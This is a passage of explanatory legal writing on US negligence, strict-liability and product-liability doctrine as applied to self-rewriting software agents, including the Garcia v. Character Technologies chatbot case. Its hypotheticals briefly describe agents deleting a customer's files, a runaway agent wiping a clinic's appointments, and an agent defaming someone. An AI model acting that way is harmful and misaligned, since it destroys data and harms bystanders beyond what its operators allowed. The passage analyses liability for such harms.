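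Judge Learned Hand suggested one way to decide whether someone was careless in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

Whether the $200 safeguard in the earlier example passes this test depends on P. For open-ended software, P is usually unknown, so a court is more likely to ask whether a known and cheap precaution was missing.

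Following the habits of one's field is only a partial defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court held these owners liable because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A researcher who released an evolving program without a sandbox could not rely on the artificial-life field's lack of rules as a defence. The ACM Code, and the containers that other builders describe in their papers, would be evidence of which precautions were practical.

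One of the two main routes to strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of tort law many courts follow, defines these as activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common use. An isolated digital organism would not meet this test. An agent that controlled machinery and rewrote itself might, but most software agents threaten data, money and reputations rather than physical safety. Agents also become harder to call uncommon as more people use them.

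The other route is product liability, which applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. As in Europe, a university that gives away research code is therefore an unlikely defendant. In a claim against the company that sells the home assistant, courts in many states would ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. The customer might propose a version that moved files to a recycling folder or asked before deleting them. Foreseeability therefore matters even though the rule is supposedly strict, so a US company has a better chance than a European one of escaping liability for behaviour that was unforeseeable.

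American courts have not decided whether software is a product, and have often treated it as a service or as information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so there was no final ruling. Because the chatbot did not rewrite itself, the case did not address whether a defect that appears only after an agent has changed its own code existed when the company sold the agent.

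Bystanders face another difficulty because many states do not allow a negligence claim for financial loss without injury or property damage, and states disagree about whether data counts as property. A clinic that lost a morning's appointments to a runaway agent might recover nothing even if the operator was plainly careless. A person defamed by an agent could sue, but would usually have to prove that a human was at fault. Courts have little experience with an operator who neither wrote the statement nor read it before it appeared. The victim can argue fault more easily if the operator leaves the statement online after a complaint.
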